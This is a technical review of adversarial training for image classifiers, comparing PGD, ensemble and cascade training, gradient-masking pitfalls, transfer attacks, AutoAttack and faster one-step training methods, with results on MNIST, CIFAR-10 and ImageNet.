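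The argument also contains an error, which took several years to come to light. Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, and Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, present a simple version. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a worst perturbation. A trainer who picks δ = 1 finds a slope of 1 and lowers θ, and the worst-case loss rises, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction,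 but that inference fails for a function with a kink, such as |θ|.

In this example θ = 0 was already the best choice, but the same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations share the highest loss, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient lowers the loss on the first perturbation by 1.0 but raises the loss on the second by 0.8, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the first weight by 0.1 would lower both losses by 0.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the worst perturbations, not just the one the attack finds.

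The landscape study found many distant maxima with nearly equal losses. This makes attacks easy to find, but it also means that training on a single attack may not lower the worst-case loss. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but a near tie can cause the same problem once the weights take a step of ordinary size.

Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative that computes a direction from several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, plain PGD training still gave better results, which they say current theory can't explain. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the usual practical view that the theorem does not strictly apply but the training works anyway. In Mądry's experiments, the loss on attacked training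 images fell steadily. But the loss also falls in one-step training, so it doesn't prove robustness, and the case for PGD training depends on tests of the finished networks.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale and 40 attack steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, this network was 99.2% accurate on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The next table gives its accuracy after PGD training. A restart is a new run of the attack from another random point, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run.

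| Test of the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% |
| PGD from a separately trained copy, 100 steps, 20 runs | 95.7% |

Testing with only the training attack would have put the network's accuracy at 93.2%, almost four points above the lowest result. Most of the difference comes from the restarts. Runs may end with similar losses, but for some images the small difference between runs is enough to change whether the network misclassifies them.

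Mądry and colleagues examined what the network had learned. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above it. Because MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, this removes much of the perturbation. The same shortcut isn't available for colour photographs. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

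Thresholds may also hinder PGD. A grey pixel at 0.4 contributes no gradient through a filter with a threshold of 0.5, although the attacker could raise it to 0.7. A random start can put the pixel above the threshold, where the gradient is useful again, and this may be one reason restarts matter on MNIST.

For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues trained a residual network and a version with ten times as many filters per layer. The training attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, and it took seven steps of size 2. The column for FGSM with a random step uses the idea that Tramèr and colleagues had introduced to expose gradient masking.

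| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

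The wide PGD-trained network was 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training and 0.0% after FGSM training. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower than after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". By 2026, RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, listed CIFAR-10 models with a robust accuracy of almost 69%.

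The two FGSM-trained networks learned to resist FGSM but failed completely under PGD. Both were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking. On ImageNet, adding a random step before the gradient step had been enough to reveal the weakness of one-step training, but here it lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A tester who relied on that attack would have measured 95.0% accuracy for the wide FGSM-trained network and wrongly concluded that it was robust.

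The wide FGSM-trained network's accuracy also fell to 0.0% under PGD attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, so an attacker did not need its weights. Against the wide PGD-trained network, attacks transferred from an FGSM-trained network were as weak as those from an ordinary network, leaving it 86.3% accurate. Only PGD-trained source networks gave much stronger transfer attacks, consistent with Na and colleagues' findings about defended source models. The strongest attacks still came from the PGD-trained network's own gradients, which suggests that those gradients were not misleading.

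### Network size, and the failure on ImageNet

A robust classifier's decision boundary has to avoid a whole cube around each training image, not just the image itself, so it may have to be much more complicated than an ordinary classifier's. Mądry and colleagues studied this effect on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a network that started with two filters in its first layer and four in its second.

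The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained with PGD they predicted the same class for every image. An attack cannot change a constant prediction, and these networks apparently could not be both stable and accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD images fell. Larger networks were also somewhat more robust to one-step attacks after ordinary training, especially at small perturbation budgets.

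Training with FGSM gave no robustness to PGD at large perturbation budgets, at any network size. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear across the whole cube of allowed perturbations, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable training attack.

The evidence that larger networks help is less striking on CIFAR-10. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later work has much more data on this.

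Model size is one possible reason why PGD training worked here when Kurakin and colleagues had gained no robustness from training against iterative attacks on ImageNet in 2016. Kurakin's group had suspected this, and ImageNet classifiers of that period had little spare capacity. Mądry and colleagues note that their result differs but do not test why.

The training recipes also differed. Attacked images made up about 23% of the loss in the standard 2016 recipe, so a network could reduce most of its loss without becoming robust, whereas they make up all of the loss in PGD training. The random start may have helped too, since a network trained only on attacks that start from the clean image could learn to distort its loss just around that image. Nobody in 2016 or 2017 varied these factors one at a time. Later groups did train ImageNet classifiers with some robustness to PGD, so the dataset alone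 can't explain the failure.

### Does PGD stand for every attack that uses gradients?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher losses than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which provides security only against attackers with limited computing power. Nearly all practical optimization in machine learning is first-order, so the conjecture would cover most attacks anyone could run. The conjecture is unproven, and its support came from the landscape study and a few other attacks that did no better than PGD.

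They invited other researchers to test it. In *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they published their training code and design but kept the weights of one trained network secret, and asked for transfer attacks. The strongest transfer attack on MNIST lowered accuracy to 92.76%. They then released the weights and ranked white-box attacks. The challenge networks are not the ones in the paper, so the figures below differ slightly from those above.

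| White-box attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 runs) | 45.21% (10 runs) |
| MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 44.03% |

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that targets one wrong class at a time. Ordinary PGD raises a loss that combines all the wrong classes, which can move the image in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has one number that the attacker can raise or lower. Raising it brings the score for class 1 closer to that of the true class but never past it, while lowering it makes the model predict class 2. A run that starts on the upper side moves towards class 1 and fails. With two random starts, each equally likely to fall on either side, PGD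 succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted always succeeds in this example because it tries each class separately.

Gowal and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear classifier, given at least one run per wrong class. In a million trials with random linear classifiers, three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time. So even without a neural network's complicated loss surface, PGD can miss adversarial examples because of the loss it maximizes.

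They also found that the usual settings, with sign steps of about a tenth of the budget, were never the best on any model they tried. By tuning the step size, the loss and the update method, they got ordinary PGD to lower the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21%, slightly lower than MultiTargeted did. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found no single loss reliable for every classifier. Switching between two losses during a run lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 or 1.39 points, depending on which two were used.

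By the time the MNIST ranking closed in 2022, after more than four years of attempts, the best attack had reduced the network's accuracy to 88.00%. This is only 1.6 points lower than with 50 restarts of PGD, which supports the conjecture for this network, but 4.5 points lower than with a single run. The conjecture therefore holds up better for carefully tuned PGD attacks than for the short default version that many papers used as a test.

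Failing to find a better attack doesn't prove that none exists. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, addressed this problem with a verifier, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. The verifier uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It is very slow, so they used only an MNIST network with 24 units in each layer and ten images, each with nine possible wrong labels.

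In the 35 cases that the verifier completed for both networks, PGD training raised the average size of the smallest successful change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. For these cases, the gain in robustness is certain, regardless of future attacks. Carlini and colleagues also found that the Carlini–Wagner attack's changes were on average about 12% larger than the true minimum, which they take as support for the conjecture. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the change the attack had found.

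The cause was the kind of isolated solution that the landscape study could not rule out. The gradient at first pointed away from the nearest adversarial example. A small step towards that example let the search find it, but random steps hardly helped.

The conjecture also covers only attacks that stay within the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues saw the MNIST network's accuracy drop sharply soon after the attack budget passed 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the network while keeping the total change across all pixels small. Some pixels changed by far more than 0.3, but the images looked barely altered, and the attacks transferred to the defended network.

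## 2018–2020: outside tests and a side-by-side comparison

The papers on ensemble, cascade and PGD training all appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of their evidence came from attacks that the inventors ran on their own networks. Over the next two years, other groups attacked the same defences, and the results differed greatly between methods.

### White-box tests of nine defences

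Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out ensemble training because its robustness claims covered only black-box attacks.

Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence and not from training. Some of these defences process the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Others change the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. A preprocessing step usually returns nearly the same image it received, so an attacker can run it normally but ignore it when computing the gradient. Against random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. With these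 and similar methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

One of the six defenses was random resizing and padding, which had come second in the NIPS 2017 competition when placed in front of the ensemble-trained network. Its inventors' strongest attack had left an Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy. An attack that averaged over the random changes, with a perturbation budget of 8, reduced this to 0%.

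Another defence, thermometer encoding, shows that training on fresh multi-step attacks does not teach a network to resist stronger attacks if the training attacks are too weak. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, using seven steps of an attack designed for the encoding, and measured 80% accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. In their own tests, attacks transferred from an ordinary PGD-trained network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which was a sign that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than PGD training had achieved without the encoding.

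PGD training and cascade training were the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8, which did not refute the original claim. They also credit Mądry and colleagues with already testing for the usual signs of masked gradients.

*Obfuscated Gradients* did not reduce the accuracy claimed for cascade training either, but that accuracy was much lower. It reports 16% at a budget of 0.015 on the 0–1 scale (about 4 on the 0–255 scale), compared with over 70% for PGD training at the same budget. The 16% is probably not an independent measurement, because it is close to the result of Na and colleagues' own Carlini–Wagner test, in which 15 of 100 images survived, and the summary table in *Obfuscated Gradients* gives 15%. A sample of 100 images can't account for a gap of more than 50 points,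 though the networks also differed in design.

### Transfer attacks on the ensemble-trained networks

The claim for ensemble training was narrower, and some early outside evidence supported it. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 test by Xiao and colleagues, who used trained generator networks to attack MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Ensemble-trained classifiers held up, often better than those trained on iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had also found that attacks computed on one of their two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks were ineffective against the other.

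But iterative attacks had transferred badly in all their ImageNet tests, and this turned out to be a weakness of the attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain it as Kurakin's group had suggested, by saying that an iterative attack overfits its source model. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, the plain iterative attack transferred less and less often.

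Their remedy is momentum. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight, and with μ = 1, the paper's setting, earlier steps keep their full weight in the running total. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down and up. The running totals are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, so the momentum attack moves it up all three times. A brief reversal is more likely to be specific to the source model than shared by other models.

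Momentum attacks computed on a single ordinary model fooled ensemble-trained networks at most 26.1% of the time at a budget of 16. Dong and colleagues then used momentum to attack six models at once by averaging their logits, the scores a network computes just before converting them into probabilities. The six included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had models closely related to the target. This raised the success rate to between 23.3% and 40.3%. The team won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 competition with this method.

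Two years later, the attacker no longer needed any defended models. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, compared which parts of an image different networks rely on. Ordinary networks mostly relied on similar regions, but defended networks relied on other regions. A perturbation fitted to an ordinary network may therefore miss the regions a defended network relies on.

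They looked for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. With shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction there are 15 × 15 = 225 versions of the image, and computing a gradient for each would take far too long. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to slightly shifted images, so they assume that its gradient at a shifted image is about the same as at the original. One gradient is then enough. For each shift, the attacker moves a copy of this gradient back by the same number of pixels, to line it up with the original image. Averaging the copies, with more weight on small shifts, amounts to blurring the gradient with a 15-by-15 filter W:

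$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the one-step version, but the blur also works inside iterative attacks. It smooths the perturbation, which may partly explain why the perturbation transfers, since preprocessing filters remove less of a smooth pattern.

The table shows how often each attack fooled the three ensemble-trained networks at a budget of 16. With "random resizing", the attack randomly changes the image's size and padding before computing each gradient.

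| Attack | Source models | Inception v3, two frozen models | Inception v3, three frozen models | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative (2017) | Six, two of them ensemble-trained | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Momentum (2017) | Six, two of them ensemble-trained | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| FGSM (2019) | Four ordinary | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Momentum (2019) | Four ordinary | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
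| Momentum with blur (2019) | Four ordinary | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Random resizing (2019) | Four ordinary | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Random resizing with blur (2019) | Four ordinary | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The 2017 and 2019 rows are not directly comparable. The 2017 test used 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly, while the 2019 test used 1,000 images from the NIPS competition and counted every misclassification. The momentum attack scored higher in 2019 even though the attacker had no defended source models, so the test conditions affect the scores. The 2019 rows can be fairly compared with each other, and in them the blur more than doubled the momentum attack's success against Inception ResNet v2.

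Tramèr and colleagues had measured a worst transfer error of 27.0% for that network, and within two years the 2019 attack raised it to 78.0%. Their theorem applied only to attacks not "much stronger" than those used in training, and these attacks were much stronger. Attackers had already had more success by including defended models among their sources. The 2019 result is worse for the defence because the attack needed only ordinary source models, which ensemble training was designed to protect against. In 82.6% of cases, the same attack fooled the denoising network that had won the NIPS competition.

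### AutoAttack and its successors

By 2020 many papers reported robust accuracy under PGD, but with different losses, step sizes and numbers of steps. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack that year as a fixed test with nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, the usual training loss. This is PGD that sets its own step size, halving it and returning to the best point so far when progress stalls.
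2. **Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss**, explained below.
3. **Fast Adaptive Boundary**, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. **Square**, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

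The DLR loss deals with overconfident networks. Write z for the logits and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest of them. The attacker tries to raise

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is 0.17 and the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the cross-entropy loss to about 0.000000002. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that rounding errors can ruin the attack. The DLR loss is still −2/3, because the factor of ten cancels.

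AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its ranking, is still the standard test, according to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a later adversarially trained network from Mądry's laboratory, which was 51.0% accurate at a budget of 8. MultiTargeted, the class-by-class version of PGD, had already reduced the accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 challenge network to 44.03%. Since these are different networks, the figures don't show which test is stronger.

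The later network's accuracy also depended heavily on how the size of an attack was measured. It had trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Against AutoAttack, it was 59.3% accurate when the Euclidean size of the change was limited to 0.5, but only 4.7% accurate when the limit was instead a total change of 12 across all pixels, on the 0–1 scale.

Scionis and colleagues object to testing at a single budget. They instead record, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of several attacks can find. If those changes are 2, 5, 9 and 12 for four images, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10. One set of attacks gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Two networks' curves can cross, so their ranking can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, all ten ImageNet networks they tested moved by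 at least two places in the ranking under the ℓ∞ norm.

They also let the tester set the number of forward or backward passes per image in advance, at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. An algorithm chose how to divide these passes among the attacks, using 17 networks. AutoAttack doesn't let the tester set the number of passes. On 13 other networks kept aside for testing, it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image for ℓ∞ attacks, with the most on the most robust networks.

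The largest of the new sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under a Euclidean budget and lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack was still stronger on eight of the 13, though by only 0.2 points on average. The new sets contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they can't fairly test a defence that obfuscates its gradients. AutoAttack's Square attack remains useful for such defences, as does an attack designed for the specific defence.

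### The three methods compared

| | Ensemble | Cascade | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Frozen ordinary models and the model in training | A frozen defended model and the model in training | The model in training |
| Fresh attacks | Only those on the model in training | Only the one-step attacks | All |
| Can the model weaken its training attacks? | Only those computed on itself | Only those computed on itself | Yes, but several steps make this much harder |
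| Threat covered | Transfer attacks from ordinary models | Some transfer and iterative attacks | White-box attacks within the training budget |
| Main weakness | White-box attacks, and transfer attacks from 2019 on | Low accuracy under strong white-box attacks | High cost, lower clean accuracy, weak outside its budget |
| White-box accuracy on CIFAR-10, budget about 4 | 16 of 100 images | 15 of 100 images | Over 70% |
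| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 91.5% | 87.3% |

In the last two rows, the ensemble and cascade columns use Na and colleagues' networks with pivot loss, and the image counts come from their Carlini–Wagner test. The white-box accuracies are the most comparable results, but they still come from different network designs and tests.

The headline figures in the original papers are much harder to compare because they come from different datasets and different kinds of attack. The best ensemble-trained network had a worst transfer error of 27.0%, or 73.0% accuracy, on ImageNet at a budget of 16, against the transfer attacks of 2017, which did not use its weights. The wide PGD-trained network was 45.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, against an attacker who had its weights. The ensemble-trained network's higher accuracy at twice the budget is therefore not evidence that ensemble training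 is more robust.

The evidence clearly favours PGD training for white-box robustness. The best method against transfer attacks alone is less clear, because none of these studies tested all three methods, trained on the same data, against the attacks of 2019.

### What each method costs

PGD training's advantage requires extra computation, which is easy to estimate. The estimate here assumes a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, and counts one forward-backward pass each time the trainer computes a gradient for one image, whether for the attack or the weight update.

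- **Ordinary training** needs one pass per image, so 50,000 per epoch.
- **One-step training** that attacks half of each batch needs 25,000 more for the attacks, which makes 75,000.
- **Ensemble training** with two frozen models attacks the model in training in only a third of the batches. If the trainer has computed the frozen models' gradients in advance, the attacks need 25,000 / 3 ≈ 8,300 passes, for a total of about 58,300.
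- **PGD training** with seven steps on every image needs 350,000 passes for the attacks and 50,000 for the weights, or 400,000.

The ensemble figure is the most optimistic. Computing the stored gradients takes 100,000 passes once, and the trainer saves that many in six epochs compared with one-step training. But the stored gradients are valid only if the images stay the same in every epoch. CIFAR-10 training usually crops and flips the images at random, so the trainer would have to compute new gradients, and the number of passes would go back up to 75,000.

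Cascade training takes at most as much computation per epoch as one-step training, because each stored attack saves a gradient computation. But it first needs a complete training run to produce the defended source network, and then 170 attack steps per image to fill the store, which is 8.5 million passes for 50,000 images. The next table gives the totals for whole runs, assuming that every network trains on 12 million images, counting repeats, which is about the length of Na and colleagues' runs.

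| Training | Preparation | Main run | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 12 million | 12 million |
| One-step | none | 18 million | 18 million |
| Ensemble, frozen models already available | 0.1 million | 14 million | 14.1 million |
| Cascade | 18 million for the source network, 8.5 million for the store | up to 18 million | up to 44.5 million |
| PGD, seven steps | none | 96 million | 96 million |

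By this count, a cascade needs less than half as many passes as PGD training. If the ensemble trainer first has to train the two frozen models, that adds 24 million passes and brings its total close to the cascade's. The cascade's 800,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images take up about 2.5 gigabytes uncompressed, but storing 16 versions of a million ImageNet photographs at Inception's input size would take over 4 terabytes.

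### Checking a robustness figure

Before believing a reported robust accuracy, a reader should find out what the attacker knew, what the budget was and how the test measured distance. Clean accuracy on the same data is also needed, since a network can look stable simply because it makes the same prediction for everything. After that, most of the useful checks concern the attack:

- **Did the tester attack the finished defence?** The attack should take account of every part of it, including any preprocessing. If the defence changed after the test, the tester needs to design a new attack.
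- **Do stronger attacks do more damage?** Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, transfer attacks that beat white-box ones, and random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Masking can still occur without any of these signs.
- **Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows?** With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image altogether. If accuracy stops falling well above zero, the attack is failing.
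- **Did the search run long enough?** More steps and restarts should barely change the result. A defence that only makes each attack slower is no more robust.
- **How did the tester combine several attacks?** Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half the images, but on opposite halves. Reporting the stronger attack gives 50% accuracy. An attacker who tries both on every image reduces it to 0%.
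- **How many images are behind the figure?** With 100 images, a difference of a few points between two defences means very little.

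## From 2019: cheaper ways to make fresh attacks, and their failures

Seven-step PGD training uses seven of every eight gradient computations to generate attacks that it trains on only once. From 2019 on, several groups tried to reduce this computation by reusing gradients, reusing old attacks or taking a single step. Their results show how fresh an attack needs to be, and that freshness alone does not make an attack useful for training.

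### One gradient for both the attack and the weights

To update the weights, a trainer runs the network forward to get the loss and then backward to get the gradients. The same backward pass can also produce the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both gradients:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation, which is left over from the previous batch.
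2. Run the network forward and backward once to get the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights.
4. Move each entry of the perturbation by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the result to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same images until the batch has had m turns, then take the next batch.

The trainer makes m times fewer passes through the data, so the total number of weight updates is the same as in ordinary training. The attacks are always slightly out of date, because the trainer computes the pixel gradient before the weight update and uses it afterwards. On the first turn of each batch, the perturbation comes from different images.

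This hardly reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a wide network trained with m = 8 was 46.8% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% after seven-step PGD training. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for PGD training and 780 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the free method scored 25.9% and PGD training 22.8%, again in about a seventh of the time.

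With m = 2, the CIFAR-10 network was 91.5% accurate on clean images but only 33.9% accurate under attack. With m = 10, clean accuracy fell to 83.9% and accuracy under attack rose to 46.3%, slightly below its level with m = 8.

### Carrying attacks from one epoch to the next

A perturbation that is one weight update old is barely stale. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested perturbations that were whole epochs old. They trained a network with PGD, saved a copy at the end of each of the three epochs before the final one, and computed attacks on the saved copies. They then measured the error rate and loss that each attack caused on its saved copy and on the final network. The results on the two networks were close, with transfer ratios above 0.93 for all three epochs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks from networks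 trained in the same way from different random seeds transferred less well.

In a second experiment, which covered longer gaps, Zheng and colleagues took one attack step per epoch and passed the perturbation on to the next epoch's network. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of this produced the same loss as a fresh 12-step PGD attack on the last network. On MNIST, 40 epochs matched a fresh 35-step attack. If the step sizes were similar, a step computed several epochs earlier contributed about as much to the attack as a new one.

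They did not measure transfer from the start of training to the end. They do report that perturbations from early epochs tend to be useless later, because the weights change drastically at first. Their training method, ATTA, therefore discards its perturbations periodically:

1. Store a perturbed copy of every training image, starting from small random noise.
2. When an image comes up, apply the usual random crop and flip to both the clean image and the stored copy.
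3. Attack the stored copy with one or more gradient steps on the current network, keeping it within the budget around the clean image.
4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the crop and flip, and save the new perturbation for the next epoch.
6. On CIFAR-10, start again from random noise every ten epochs. On MNIST, never reset.

Step 5 matters because an old perturbation is useful only if it still lines up with the image. When Zheng and colleagues reused perturbations without undoing the crop and flip, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.6%.

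With one step per epoch, ATTA reached 51.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 after 134 minutes of training, while ten-step PGD training took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.1%. Reuse explains only part of the time saved. One-step training without reuse took 435 minutes, although it needs about as many gradients per batch as ATTA, so roughly a factor of three must come from other differences, such as ATTA's short run of 40 epochs. The MNIST comparison isolates the effect of reuse better. Adding reuse to one-step training raised robust accuracy from 15.8% to 96.3% and training time from 226 to 297 seconds. Forty-step PGD training took 3,933 seconds and reached 96.2%.

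ATTA uses each stored perturbation as a good starting point and takes at least one fresh attack step before the network trains on the result, unlike the fixed sets of attacks that had failed in earlier experiments. According to *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), the method's main drawback is the memory needed for the stored perturbations. For CIFAR-10 with padded images, they contain about 240 million numbers.

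### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the free method worked mainly because its attacks didn't start at the clean image. They went back to FGSM and changed the starting point:

1. Add an independent random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel by 1.25ε in the direction of its sign.
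3. Clip the perturbation to the budget and update the weights on the attacked image.

This method takes two gradient computations per image, one for the attack and one for the weights. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, it gave 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Training with FGSM started from the clean image gave 0.0%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, as the free method does, gave 42.4%, and a random start with the same step size of ε gave 44.0%.

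R+FGSM training, which had failed in 2017, also used a random start, but its random step and its gradient step were each fixed at half the budget. Wong and colleagues compared variants of this method on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten random seeds each. The 2017 version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start uniformly from the whole budget raised the average to 72.9%, and also taking a full gradient step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

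The robustness on MNIST was real, at least for small networks and a perturbation budget of 0.1. A verifier proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within that budget after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

The next table compares each method with the PGD baseline from the same paper, all on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8. The hardware, networks and test attacks differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

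| Paper | Training | Test attack | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Free, m = 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 86.0% | 46.8% | 13 hours |
| | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 90 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | ATTA, 1 step | PGD, 20 steps | 85.7% | 51.0% | 2.2 hours |
| | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | 87.5% | 47.1% | 34 hours |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 step, random start | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
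| | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues describe their method as being as effective as PGD training, but this is true only in comparison with the 45.8% that Mądry's group had published. When Wong and colleagues trained the same network with PGD and the same fast training techniques, it was 4.6 points more robust than with their method.

Most of their speed-up also came from faster training techniques, including half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. With the faster techniques and a smaller network, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and one-step training reached it in 6.3 minutes. Replacing PGD with a one-step attack therefore sped up training by less than a factor of three.

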